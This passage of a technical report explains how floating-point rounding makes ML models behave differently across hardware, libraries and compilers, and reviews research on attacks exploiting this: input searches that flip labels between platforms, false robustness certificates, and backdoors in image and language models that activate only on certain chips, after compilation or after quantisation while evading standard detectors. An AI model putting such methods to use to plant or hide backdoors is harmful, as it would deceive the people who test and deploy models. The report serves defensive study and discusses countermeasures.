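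The table shows how often the search succeeded, from the least to the most successful pair of libraries. For each pair, the search started from 1,024 test pictures, or 128 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Pictures | Two CPU libraries | A CPU library and cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9–18% | 95–96% |
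| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 27–44% | 100% |

The GPU made little difference for the clothing pictures, whose model has no convolutions. In the other two models, PyTorch appears to use the same convolution code with every CPU library, so only the last layers differ between CPU libraries. It uses separate convolution code on a GPU. The very high success rates therefore probably come from the convolutions, and comparing two CPU platforms with different convolution code might also give higher rates.

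As with the medical images, these rates come from a deliberate search and don't apply to unaltered pictures. They also depend on the search method. The older method that Schlögl and colleagues used to identify processors succeeded on 67 percent of the small colour photographs when comparing a CPU library with a GPU library, but on only 1.4 percent when comparing two CPU libraries.

Möller, Pirch and colleagues then sampled inputs around each picture they had found, allowing pixel values between the 256 levels. Nearly all the pictures lay in a small region where the libraries disagreed. These regions rarely extended beyond 100 ULPs when both libraries ran on a CPU, but reached up to about 100,000 ULPs between a CPU and a GPU library on the small colour photographs.

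For a pixel in the brighter half of the range, 100 ULPs is less than 1/600 of the step between adjacent levels, and 100,000 ULPs is about one and a half steps. Most regions where CPU libraries disagree are therefore much narrower than the spacing between valid pictures, which helps explain why the search failed more often for those libraries.

### Two defences

Adversarial training, a standard defence against manipulated inputs, trains the model on altered pictures so that it learns to label them correctly. It lowered the success rate of the search by 30 to 40 percent, though the attacker could recover some of that loss by searching for longer. The training moves the decision boundary, but the boundary's position still differs slightly between the two platforms.

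Möller, Pirch and colleagues propose a defence that adds a little noise to every picture before the model processes it. The defence computes the noise from the picture and a secret key, so the same picture always gets the same noise and the model's answers stay repeatable. An attacker without the key can't predict which side of the boundary the noisy picture will fall on.

They made the noise about as large as the largest regions of disagreement and assumed the attacker knew everything except the key. The attack's success rate fell from 19.2 percent to zero on the clothing pictures. On the small colour photographs, it fell from 95.3 percent to zero for disagreements between a CPU and a GPU library, and from 18.0 to 0.69 percent for disagreements between CPU libraries. The defence did not reduce the models' ordinary accuracy. They did not report testing it on ImageNet, where the undefended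 models were most vulnerable.

The noise hides the gap between the boundaries but doesn't close it, so an ordinary picture can still fall in it by chance. An attacker who obtained the key could presumably search for the gap as before. Keeping the model and the libraries secret would also make the search harder, but Möller, Pirch and colleagues don't consider that reliable, because few people treat a library's name as sensitive.

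### A boundary that moves between runs

In some programs the boundary moves even on a single machine. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that use atomic adds, whose order can change from run to run. Atomic adds are rare in language models but common in graph neural networks, which process data such as links between documents.

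Shanmugavelu and colleagues began with a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 products and checks whether the total is below zero. They chose inputs for which the exact total is zero. Over 1,000 identical runs on an H100, the computed total varied by up to 0.9 billionths in either direction. When they tried a larger set of addition orders themselves, it varied by up to 3 billionths.

They then moved the input away from the boundary in tiny steps. Beyond a certain distance, the repeated runs all gave the same label, but some of the possible orders still changed the label at more than three times that distance. A developer who runs a test a thousand times and always sees the same label may therefore have missed an order that changes it.

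Someone who shares the GPU can also influence the order of addition by running other work at the same time. For inputs close enough to the boundary, this pushed the simple classifier towards a chosen label in at least 82.7 percent of runs, without changing the input. Shanmugavelu and colleagues estimate that standard tests can overstate a model's robustness by up to 4.6 percent because they ignore this order.

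### What a robustness guarantee promises

Since tests can miss such cases, some researchers try to prove that a model has none. A robustness guarantee, or certificate, for an input *x* is a claim that the model gives every input within a distance ε of *x* the same label as *x*. Programs called verifiers or certifiers produce these proofs. A verifier is *sound* if it never issues a false certificate, and *complete* if it can certify every input for which the claim is true.

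Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a check that takes only milliseconds. It uses the margin *m*, which is the leading score minus a rival's score, and a number *L* (a Lipschitz constant), which limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. The certifier approves the input if, for every rival,

m > L × ε

If *m* is 2, *L* is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 1.5, so the leader stays ahead.

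This reasoning is correct for real numbers, but the deployed model rounds. Suppose *m* is 1.500001. The input passes the check, although the margin could shrink to 0.000001 somewhere within the allowed distance. If rounding on the deployed machine can shift the margin by 0.00001, the machine may give a different label there. Choosing a larger *L* doesn't solve the problem in general, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

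Rounding can also affect the certifier's calculations. If the certifier computes *m* slightly too high or *L* slightly too low, it may approve an input that would fail the check in exact arithmetic.

### Early counterexamples

The first demonstrations are several years old and used the verifiers of their time. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be complete. They took 32 test images from each of two collections and darkened each image until the verifier only just approved it. Then they looked for a nearby image that the deployed model labelled differently.

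Jia and Rinard tried this with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd's method, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The false certificates were for the darkened pictures, not the originals. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, did not certify any of the darkened handwritten digits, but they could still get a false certificate from it with a network built for the purpose.

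Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test pictures. For a linear classifier with weights *w* and constant *b*, the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, measured as a distance. If rounding makes the computed *R* slightly too large, some inputs within that distance are already across the boundary.

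Jin and colleagues counted their attack's successes in two ways. The lenient count used the size of each change as computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can underestimate it. The strict count used an upper bound on the true size. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time by the lenient count and 5 percent by the strict one. On classifiers trained to distinguish two handwritten digits, the highest success rates were 23.2 and 0.16 percent, respectively. Many of the lenient successes may therefore have involved changes slightly larger than the certificate allowed.

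They also tested a small neural network trained in the ordinary way. For each of 9,671 test pictures, they found a nearby picture with a different label, then used a verifier to check whether the original was safe up to that distance. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the originals as safe (15.8 percent). This test used only the lenient measurement.

Subtracting a small safety allowance from every certified distance is not always enough, because rounding errors grow with the number of inputs and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues could construct a linear classifier for which subtracting 0.1 was too little. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the certifier replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, always rounds the limits outwards, and reports the lower limit of the certified distance. This method stopped every attack on the random linear classifiers.

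### Why careful rounding in the verifier is not enough

Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding error in the verifier's own calculation, but the deployed model may add the same numbers in a different order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed model's result can then fall outside the verifier's bounds.

In the first section's toy arithmetic, which keeps one significant digit, a verifier that computes 7 + 4 − 5 by starting with 4 − 5, for example, never has to round, so both of its limits are 6. A machine that adds from the left gets 5, which the verifier has ruled out. If the verifier also adds from the left, 7 + 4 lies between 10 and 20, and its final limits, after rounding, are 5 and 20. These include the machine's answer but may be too wide to prove anything.

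Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is sound if it follows the deployed machine's order of operations, precision and rounding exactly. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results, and sorting the numbers by size doesn't reliably find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

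They also tested eight well-known verifiers on networks they had altered to misbehave at a particular precision or order of addition. Every verifier failed on at least two of the five kinds of network in the comparison. One of those two never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, but a verifier that claims to cover every order of addition should still have rejected it.

Szász and colleagues describe deployed models as inherently random, which would make the task look hopeless. By Cankaya's account, most GPU kernels are more predictable than that, so a provider could in principle tell a verifier exactly which order its server uses. The description would be long, however. For a certificate to hold on a real server, the proof would have to cover:

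- the number format, the rounding rule and the treatment of extremely small numbers
- the order of addition in every kernel that the server might choose, including at other batch sizes
- the method used for each convolution, and any operations that the compiler fuses
- the way the chip approximates functions such as the exponential
- rounding in the verifier's own calculations

Jia and Rinard had already suggested that verifiers should at least state which implementations their results apply to.

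### What a sound guarantee costs

Murray keeps the fast check but adds an allowance for rounding:

m > L × ε + E

Here *E* is an upper limit on how much rounding can reduce the margin, both at *x* and at every other input within ε of it. Textbook limits of this kind hold for any order of addition, so the certifier doesn't need to search for the worst one. But because *E* assumes the worst case, the certifier rejects some inputs that are safe.

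To test whether the allowance was necessary, Murray first attacked an existing certifier that does its own calculations without rounding and has a machine-checked proof. It still issued false certificates for models running in FP32, but only for distances of up to about two millionths. In FP16, the distances reached 0.009. At the distances normally used for these models, 0.141 to 0.3, Murray found no false certificate for any ordinary test picture.

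The danger to an ordinary FP32 model therefore seems small, but the certifier could not check this because it did not measure the rounding errors. When Murray altered the weights to enlarge those errors, the search refuted between 24 and 370 certificates per model, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

The table shows how the allowance lowers the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier approves. The last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the model to reduce *E*.

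| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
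| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |

The colour photographs lose the most. They contain many more numbers, and the change that the certificate allows is small compared with the whole input, so the rounding allowance takes up more of the margin. Their larger network does not explain the loss, because the model for characters in 62 classes has the same design and loses less than one point.

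Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU. In FP32, ERAN kept nearly all of its certified and correct results on the handwritten digits, but only 1 to 70 percent of them on the other four image tasks. Murray got these results with ERAN set to count less rounding than it should, because the normal FP32 version certified almost nothing on those four tasks.

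Neither tool certified anything in FP16. The worst-case error of a long sum grows roughly with the number of terms, and in FP16 each addition can be off by one part in 2,048. The colour photographs have 3,072 input values, so the possible error is as large as the sum. GPUs usually add 16-bit products in FP32, which makes the actual error much smaller, and Murray suggests accounting for this in future versions. For now, the method doesn't work in the formats that most language models use.

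It also covers only simple networks without convolutions and leaves fused operations and hardware-specific kernels to later work. Even the FP32 tests could not use TensorFlow's usual code, because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the program that issues the certificates.

#### Checking the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of an error this can catch. The function x / (|x| + 1) should never decrease as *x* grows, but in FP32 it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.000003.

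Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 problems written in the programming language C, with up to 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average the tools solved 11 percent correctly, gave a wrong answer for 3 percent and reached no verdict on the rest. They solved 42 percent of the problems about single layers, but less than 10 percent in every category of whole networks, although the largest network had only 170,000 weights. More recent versions have not clearly improved. The 2024 version of ESBMC, a tool that Manino and colleagues help to develop, solved 162 problems, the 2025 version solved 231 (with ten wrong answers) and the 2026 version solved 114.

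Proofs about single GPU kernels are easier to obtain. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), language models write kernels and a checker tries to prove that each one performs the same calculation as a PyTorch reference. For one common function, the proof needed no human help and holds however the chip rounds the exponential. The checker also rejected a kernel because of a real floating-point discrepancy, which led to a repair. Such a proof shows that two programs have the same structure, but it doesn't bound how far rounding can move a whole network's scores. It could still help show that a verifier and a server are working from the same calculation.

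#### Avoiding floating-point numbers

A network that computes with whole numbers avoids most of these problems. As long as the totals fit into the available digits, whole numbers add up exactly in any order, so the verifier and the server get the same result. Jia and Rinard pointed out that sound and complete verifiers already existed for networks with extremely coarse number formats. But in 2020 researchers knew much less about training such networks to be robust. In 2025, Szász and colleagues still mentioned fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as whole-number multiples of a small fixed unit, as a promising alternative.

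## Models altered to misbehave only on certain hardware or after compilation

The searches in the previous section changed a picture but not the model. An attacker who can change the model can instead choose an ordinary photograph and adjust the model until two platforms label it differently.

Attackers get that chance because many organisations download models instead of training their own, and anyone can upload a model to a public site such as Hugging Face. A careful company tests a downloaded model before using it, but often on a different platform from the one that will run it for customers. Its engineers may have cheaper chips than the production servers, or they may test the model before a compiler has optimised it. In the notation of the first section, they check f(x; h₁), but their customers get f(x; h₂).

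A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model to appear only under a chosen condition. The condition is usually something in the input, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a picture. In the attacks described here, the condition is partly or entirely the execution environment.

The chips and compilers in these attacks are genuine and work as their makers intended, but other researchers have studied tampered hardware. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor entirely inside the accelerator. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2026) split a backdoor between a chip and a model. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the altered HAMLOCK model classifies marked pictures correctly without the tampered chip, so it passes the usual tests and scans. Both attacks require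 access to the chip, whereas the attacks that use genuine hardware only require the attacker to publish a model.

### Backdoors that depend on the chip

In the attack by Möller and colleagues, outlined in the first section, one chosen picture gets the wrong label on one chip and the right label on another. The attacker has to know which types of chip the victim uses, and wants the model to label all other pictures as before.

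Möller and colleagues tested the attack in January 2026 with three common image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer) on five Nvidia platforms: the H100, A100, A40 and Quadro RTX 6000 GPUs, and an A100 split into virtual parts. For each pair of platforms, they made 100 attempts, each with a fresh copy of the model and a randomly chosen photograph.

In FP32, the average success rate for each platform was between 94 and 100 percent, apart from one pair of platforms. That pair, the ordinary and the virtual A100, gave bit-identical results on ResNet-18, so the attacker had no difference to exploit. Möller and colleagues write that every other pair was above 94 percent, but the spread they report for the Vision Transformer implies that some were nearer 90. Nearly every attempt succeeded in the 16-bit formats. The altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their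 normal performance, so an accuracy test would not have aroused suspicion.

The high success rate in FP32 matters because Yuan and colleagues recommend that format for reproducible results. FP32 makes accidental changes rare, but an attacker who can create a tie needs only a very small deviation.

Möller and colleagues also tried to make a model wrong on exactly one platform and right on all the others. This worked in 90 to 99 percent of attempts with two of the models. With the third, the Vision Transformer, it worked in at least 90 percent of attempts when the target was either version of the A100, but in only 64 to 69 percent when the target was one of the other three GPUs.

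When backdoors for several pictures were planted in one model, the success rate fell with each added picture. It stayed above 50 percent for up to four pictures, and the attack became ineffective with five. The decision boundary must pass very close to each picture, and the adjustments that move it there interfere with one another and with the model's normal operation.

Möller and colleagues looked for the source of the deviations by running the first layers of an altered model on one GPU and the rest on another, moving the switchover point one layer at a time. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, the difference built up over many layers. In the Vision Transformer, the first layer could contribute most of it, but on some pairs of GPUs that layer gave identical results and the attack succeeded just as often. Making one kernel consistent across GPUs would therefore not be enough to prevent the attack.

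### Removing a hardware-triggered backdoor

Möller and colleagues tested four defences on the backdoors they had made.

Adding random noise to the input had little effect on the backdoors up to about 1,000 ULPs, but beyond that they quickly stopped working. For a bright pixel, 1,000 ULPs is less than 1/60 of the step between two brightness levels. Somewhat larger noise would still be invisible and would probably not affect accuracy, although the paper reports no test of this.

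Changing the batch size did not reliably disable the backdoors. The attacker had prepared each backdoor for a batch of one, and the researchers then put copies of the picture into larger batches. The share of backdoors that still worked was near 100 percent, about 50 or 20 percent, or almost zero, depending on the model and the pair of GPUs.

The other two defences were mixed precision, which runs parts of an FP32 model in a 16-bit format, and fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on clean data. The table shows the percentage of backdoors that still worked.

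| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Fine-tuning, one step | 5.98 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning, three steps | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning works so well because the attack depends on the exact position of the boundary, and almost any change to the weights moves it. Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for this reason, but it requires some training data and the right to modify the model. A company that has already tested the original version may also have to repeat its tests on the new one.

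In all four experiments, the attacker prepared the backdoor without accounting for the defence. An attacker who expected mixed precision could presumably prepare the model for it, since attacks on models in 16-bit formats succeeded just as well. Random noise is harder to prepare for because the attacker can't know it in advance.

### What it means for a compiler to preserve a model

Compiling a model can also trigger misbehavior, because compilers fuse and reorder operations, which changes the rounding. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, asked whether an official, unmodified compiler can turn a harmless model into one with a backdoor. Earlier work had used compilers that an attacker had tampered with. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at IEEE S&P 2026, according to Columbia University's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*.

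The answer depends on what users expect a compiler to preserve. Chen and colleagues write M(x) for the scores that the original model gives to an input x, and C(x) for the compiled model's scores. They define three kinds of equivalence:

| Name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | M(x) = C(x) for every possible input |
| Decision equivalence | M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring class for every possible input |
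| Observable decision equivalence | M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring class for every input in a tested sample |

Semantic equivalence implies decision equivalence, which implies observable decision equivalence, but neither implication holds in reverse. If a model gives "cat" a score of 2.000001 before compilation and 2.000002 afterwards, the two versions are not semantically equivalent, although they may still output the same label.

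Chen and colleagues tested PyTorch's own compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime. They compiled three image classifiers with each one, for an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU, and compared the classifiers' outputs on 100 randomly chosen test pictures before and after compilation. The scores changed in all 18 combinations of compiler, classifier and hardware, so none of the compilers preserved semantic equivalence, but they all passed the sample test because the labels never changed.

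That test is weak evidence of decision equivalence. Even if the label changed for 3 percent of ordinary pictures, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Testing more pictures would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help against an attacker, who can choose a mark that appears in none of the test pictures. The model will then pass however large the sample is. Testing every possible picture isn't feasible, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits.

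### Backdoors that appear after compilation

In the attack that Chen and colleagues demonstrate, the attacker trains or fine-tunes a model and publishes it. The victim checks the model, compiles it and deploys it. Compilation is routine, and a model may not run on a phone without it. The attacker has a copy of the same compiler but never touches the victim's.

The attacker wants a small mark on a picture to have no effect before compilation, but to make the compiled model give a label the attacker chose. This backdoor is much more useful than one tied to a single photograph, because the attacker can put the mark on any picture.

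Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with 0.65 to 21 million weights, using all three compilers on both the CPU and the GPU. The table gives the results for PyTorch's compiler on the GPU, in percent. The accuracy columns compare an ordinary model with the attacker's version, both after compilation. The last two columns show how often the mark produced the attacker's label.

| Model and number of classes | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, altered | Mark works before compilation | Mark works after compilation |
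|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, 10 | 88.61 | 87.65 | 10.80 | 100.00 |
| VGG16, 10 | 93.04 | 90.09 | 9.96 | 100.00 |
| ResNet18, 100 | 77.58 | 76.13 | 1.26 | 100.00 |
| VGG19, 100 | 73.26 | 72.71 | 1.02 | 99.98 |
| ResNet34, 200 | 67.12 | 65.50 | 0.71 | 99.90 |
| ResNeXt29, 200 | 65.66 | 63.64 | 0.89 | 96.65 |

Before compilation, the mark worked about as often as a random guess. After compilation, its success rate ranged from 96.6 to 100 percent in the full results, although the abstract reports 100 percent. On unmarked pictures, the original and compiled versions' predictions matched at least 99.9 percent of the time. The altered models were up to three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, but a buyer would notice this only by comparing them with a clean version.

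The researchers also ran four well-known backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) on the models before compilation. All four gave the altered models scores similar to those of clean models, while a conventional backdoor stood out. These detectors look for signs that some pattern has an abnormal influence on the model, and no such influence existed before compilation.

Defenders could scan the compiled model instead, though Chen and colleagues did not report trying this. Some detectors need to trace how each pixel affects the result, and a compiled model often lacks the functions to do so. STRIP works by altering inputs and observing the outputs, so it could in principle run on a compiled model.

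The attacker doesn't always have to guess the compiler correctly. A backdoor prepared for one compiler and chip often worked with others, though the success rate varied widely. A backdoor can also work in only one set-up. One model responded to the mark 99.8 percent of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU, and no more often than chance in the five other set-ups.

#### Removing it

Fine-tuning was less effective than against hardware-triggered backdoors. It reduced the success rate from 100 percent to 24.4 and 18.4 percent on two classifiers with 10 classes, where chance is about 10 percent, and to 4.8 percent on one with 100 classes, where chance is about 1 percent. This is probably because these models have learned a response to the mark, which survives small changes to the weights better than a decision boundary that has to pass very close to one picture.

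Formal verification of the compiler doesn't yet solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues note that existing tools check for errors in a compiler's logic and cover only some of its transformations. A compiler can fuse two operations without making a logical error and still change how the result is rounded. A useful proof would have to bound these rounding differences, which is difficult for whole networks.

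### Naturally occurring triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also tested models that nobody had altered to misbehave. They took the 100 image models with the most downloads on Hugging Face in January 2025, one of which had more than 220 million, and compiled them with PyTorch on a GPU. For each model, they started with 100 photographs and searched for a version of each photograph that made the model's two highest scores almost equal. If compilation changed the label, they replaced as many pixels as possible with random values and called the remaining pixels a trigger. They found triggers for 31 of the models.

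Nobody planted these triggers, and they are large. In one example, the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels without losing the effect. That is about half of a picture of the usual size for such models (224 by 224), so the trigger covered the other half. The label also changed only between the two leading candidates, which gives an attacker much less control than a planted backdoor.

It is also unclear how often the original and compiled models still gave different labels once half the picture was random. Chen and colleagues kept removing pixels as long as the trigger worked at least 80 percent of the time. Elsewhere, they count a success whenever the compiled model gives the target label, regardless of which label the original model gives. If they did the same here, some of the triggers may be patterns that produce the target label both before and after compilation. The safer conclusion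 is that at least 31 of the 100 models have inputs whose label changes when the model is compiled, much like the inputs whose label changes with the linear algebra library.

### Language models

Chen and colleagues included two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. After compilation, the mark worked 99 percent of the time on both. But these models are small and older than today's chatbots, and they choose a label instead of writing text.

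Wang, Yang and colleagues (2027), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, extended the idea to more recent language models. The attacker publishes an altered model or a small add-on for one. The victim tests it in PyTorch's ordinary mode, then switches on an optimisation to make it faster. The backdoor is meant to work only when the optimisation is on and the prompt contains a particular piece of text. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and the figures here come from a revised version.

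The tests covered seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights and four tasks: judging the sentiment of a film review, making a medical decision, choosing a robot's action and choosing how an AI agent uses a tool. The average success rate was 85.1 percent with PyTorch's compiler, 95.4 percent with conversion to 8-bit integers and 61.7 percent with CUDA Graphs, which records a series of GPU operations and replays them.

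These rates are harder to interpret because every question had only two possible answers, so an unaltered model could also score highly if it happened to prefer the attacker's answer. One unaltered model gave that answer to every medical question. Adding two rates together gives a better measure. In the 14 cases where the paper compares methods in detail, all using PyTorch's compiler, the altered models gave the normal answer to 89.5 percent of marked prompts in ordinary mode and the attacker's answer to 86.0 percent after compilation. These figures would add up to 100 if compilation had no effect. They add up to 175.5, so compilation must have changed the answer to at least 75.5 percent of marked prompts.

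Even in ordinary mode, about one in ten marked prompts got the attacker's answer, so the backdoor was not perfectly hidden. A tester would have to know the marking text to see this.

When Wang and colleagues moved the models prepared for PyTorch's compiler to vLLM, the average success rate fell to 55.3 percent, and the rate was at least 50 percent in 17 of 28 cases. Because there were only two possible answers, rates near 50 percent are weak evidence that this kind of backdoor survives a change of inference engine.

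They tested three defences:

- Noise added inside the model reduced the average success rate from 85.0 to 47.1 percent, but it made almost no difference to one of the seven models.
- Running the model at higher precision left the success rate at 77.1 percent. The normal answer in ordinary mode became much rarer, though, falling from 89.1 to 23.0 percent of marked prompts. These two figures add up to about 100, so the two modes now gave almost the same answers. The higher precision had turned the attack into a conventional backdoor, which responds to the marking text with or without the optimisation.
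- Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate to 0.6 percent on average and 2 percent at most.

Each result comes from a single run with 80 test questions per task. Wang and colleagues took the higher-scoring of two permitted answers as the model's answer, so the models did not write free text. The experiments therefore show that the choice of optimisation can control one decision by a language model, but not how the attack would work over a long reply.

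#### Backdoors that depend on quantisation

Converting a model to 8-bit integers, called quantisation, differs from the other two optimisations because it changes the stored weights. It rounds far more coarsely than a change in the order of addition, which gives an attacker more room to hide a backdoor. Quantisation attacks predate those that use compilers or chips. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) warns of the same gap in testing, because a company that evaluates a model only at its original precision never carries out the step that activates the backdoor.

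Most of these attacks assume the attacker controls all of the model's weights or the quantisation process. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker does not know how the victim will quantise the model and supplies only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users add to a model they already trust. Checking that the main model came from a reputable source would therefore not prevent the attack.

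### From the laboratory to deployed systems

The hardware-triggered attack is the most precise of these and probably the most fragile. A picture that differs from the attacker's by noise well below one brightness level may no longer have any effect, so photographing the same object again would not work. Many services resize or compress the pictures they receive, which changes pixels by far more than such noise, so the attacker would have to know exactly how the service prepares its inputs or supply a file that reaches the model unchanged.

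The attacker also needs to know the victim's software. Möller and colleagues varied only the hardware and processed one picture at a time. On a busy server, the batch size keeps changing, and a library update can introduce new kernels. The experiments with batches suggest that such changes would disable some backdoors but not others. But differences in software also give an attacker more deviations to exploit, so Möller and colleagues regard their tests as conservative.

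The compiler attack seems more likely to work in practice because it doesn't depend on one exact picture and still succeeded when the researchers changed the size or position of the mark. But they added the mark digitally to small pictures of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and the largest image classifier they attacked had 21 million weights. The attack remains untested with a printed mark seen through a camera.

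For large language models, the evidence covers only choices between two options. A chatbot's long replies vary between platforms even without an attack, which makes an attacker's change harder to spot but also harder to control. Models that make single decisions, such as a filter that approves or blocks a message, are more like the systems in these experiments.

An attacker who can publish a model can also plant a conventional backdoor, which works on every platform and requires no knowledge of the victim's equipment. Attacks that depend on hardware or compilation are more elaborate, and are worthwhile only against a victim who examines models before using them. Such a victim can fine-tune the model where possible, then run the same examination on the compiled version, on the production hardware. Comparing the test and production platforms on ordinary inputs is less useful, because these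 models are designed to give matching outputs on both.

A service could also flag inputs whose two highest scores are almost equal and send them to a person. This could catch a hardware-triggered backdoor, because the target picture produces such a near-tie. It would probably not catch the compiler attack, which amplifies the deviation inside the model and can end with a clear lead for the attacker's label.

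None of these papers reports such an attack outside the laboratory. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim who reran the suspicious input on a development machine would get the right answer and might blame a temporary fault.

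## Making inference reproducible, and what it costs

A model's output can be reproducible across runs, server loads or kinds of hardware. Most language models already give the same output on every run if the server processes exactly the same batches. Most published remedies are designed to keep the output the same under every load, so that the reply a user gets doesn't depend on how many other people are using the server. Getting the same output on different kinds of hardware is harder, and few remedies address it.

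### Batch-invariant kernels

In September 2025, Thinking Machines released kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Keeping the order fixed sometimes leaves part of the GPU idle.

For normalisation, one core adds up all of a token's numbers, even when there are so few tokens that most cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, one core computes each entire sum, using the same tile size for every batch. For attention, the kernel still splits the list of earlier tokens among cores, but it fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. If each piece holds 256 tokens, a list of 1,000 always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

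Thinking Machines tested the kernels by sending a language model the same request 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different replies with the ordinary kernels and only one with the batch-invariant kernels.

Reproducibility also depends on how the engine splits long prompts. In its account of SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS describes two prompts of 6,000 tokens each. The engine processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so it would normally take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. But the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, and that cut would fall inside a piece, so the deterministic mode cuts the second prompt after 2,048 tokens instead.

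LMSYS reports that Thinking Machines' version ran 61.5 percent slower than ordinary inference. SGLang reduced the slowdown to an average of 34.35 percent on a model with 8 billion weights. That average covers two attention implementations and excludes a third, whose slowdown was 45 to 55 percent.

Much of the slowdown comes from matrix multiplication. Gond and colleagues measured a peak of 527 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's ordinary kernel and 194 trillion for the batch-invariant one. The slower kernels also delay users who don't need reproducible answers. With 11 requests in a batch, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode. When one of the 11 requests had to be reproducible, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

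### What the engines offer in late 2026

vLLM and SGLang have both adopted the approach. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page, still describes the feature as a beta version. It works on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and the page lists dozens of models that passed its tests. DeepSeek has also built batch-invariant kernels into the software that trains its DeepSeek-V4 model, according to Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*.

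Qin and colleagues tested the two engines' modes by comparing the model's next-token scores bit for bit. They varied the batch, how the engine split the prompt, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. They also compared the scores for text generated one token at a time with the scores for the same text processed all at once as a prompt.

On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations of engine and attention implementation matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with an implementation written in the Triton language, matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated text and prompts. On Gemma-3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, all four combinations failed some comparisons of every type. Even when only the batch changed, they matched in 65 to 86 percent of cases. An operator therefore has to test the particular model and settings rather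 than rely on the name of the mode.

Qin and colleagues wrote an engine, Vosti, and a machine-checked proof that its scores don't depend on the load. The proof assumes that the GPU kernel compiler is correct. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

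### Keeping the fast kernels

Many fast kernels add in the same order every time they receive a batch of the same shape, wherever a request sits in it. LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues presented in January 2026, uses this to check text after generating it:

1. The engine generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch the request happens to join.
2. It processes those tokens again, all at once, in a batch of fixed shape. The result of this check doesn't depend on the load.
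3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored numbers from the fast run with those from the check, and continues from there.

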